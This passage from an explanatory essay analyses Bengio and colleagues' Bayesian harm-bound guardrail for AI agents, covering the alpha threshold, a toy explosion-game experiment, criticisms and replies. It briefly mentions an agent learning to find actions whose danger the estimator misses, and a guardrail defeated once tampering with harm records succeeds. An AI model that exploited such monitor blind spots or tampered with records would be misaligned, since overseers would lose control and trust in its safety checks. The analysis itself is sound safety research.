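The guardrail now ranks the theories by posterior weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a share α of the combined weight of that theory and all theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is on the list at every step, so the highest harm probability that any listed theory assigns to an action is at least the true one, for every action at every step.

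The difficulty is choosing α. If the true theory has a prior weight of 1% and δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.0005. If the true theory takes 80 bits to write down and the prior weight halves with every bit, its prior weight is about 10⁻²⁴ and α must be below 4 × 10⁻²⁶. A guardrail that takes into account every theory with at least that much weight would probably include one that predicts disaster for almost any action.

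#### The toy experiment

The experiment used a game in which exact calculation is possible. In each of 10,000 episodes, an agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps. Each action was described by ten features, each present or absent, and its average reward was the number of present features that were also on a hidden list. The agent started with equal weight on all 1,024 possible lists. If a reward exceeded a threshold, a device exploded and the episode ended, so high rewards caused the harm.

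With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and both deaths and rewards were low. With α close to 1, it seldom intervened and deaths were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that averages over the posterior, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The theorem doesn't cover these middle values. The true list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the guarantee holds only for α up to about 0.001, and 95% confidence requires an α below 0.00005. When α was large, the guardrail usually understated the risk of actions that were harmful half the time.

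The game also favours plain averaging because the hidden lists came from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior. This guaranteed that the posterior's average predictions were calibrated. The cautious rule should matter most when the prior is poor, which this experiment did not test.

#### Criticisms and replies

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the harm bound, accepts the theorems but objects to the condition that the true theory has prior weight. Checking this condition would require verifying that the system's set of theories includes an adequate model of the world, which the note argues is the safety problem in another form. It adds that the guarantee has no approximate version to fall back on if the condition fails.

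The last point is only partly right. Bengio and colleagues explain that, for i.i.d. data, the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth when the true theory is missing. But "closest" here means closest in predicting the observations, so the closest theory may be badly wrong about harm, particularly if harm never appears in the data. The bound would then hold for that theory's harm probability instead of the real one. If several theories are equally close, the posterior may never settle. In the paper's example, the truth is a fair coin and the candidates are two coins with opposite biases. Their odds follow a random walk and swing to both extremes infinitely often, for the same reason that the odds between the two models on the disputed questions were so large. The paper gives no similar result for data that are not i.i.d.

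Bengio and colleagues agree that the assumption is demanding and list it among their open problems. They hope to derive bounds from partial explanations, similar to the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong, so that no single theory would have to model everything correctly. The note describes the theorems as a sound first step. It also lists as an objection that the set of theories must be countable, but this restricts less in practice because every theory that a computer program can express belongs to a countable set.

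Another objection is that exact posteriors over theories of the world are far beyond current methods. Bengio proposes training neural networks to approximate them, and argues that these estimates can approach the true posterior with more computation and no additional data, so growing computing power would make the guardrail safer. The estimates would still contain errors at any given time. The paper leaves open how to correct for these errors, how to keep an agent from learning to find actions whose danger the estimator misses, and how to limit excessive caution, though for the last it suggests that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

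Missing labels are a problem here too. Suppose one theory defines harm as what occurred, and another defines it as what someone recorded. While the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so their odds stay at the prior odds. If the records fail, the data favour the second theory, which is wrong. With a small enough α, both theories stay on the list until the first failure. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can try to block the first attempt, but this protection ends once an attempt succeeds.
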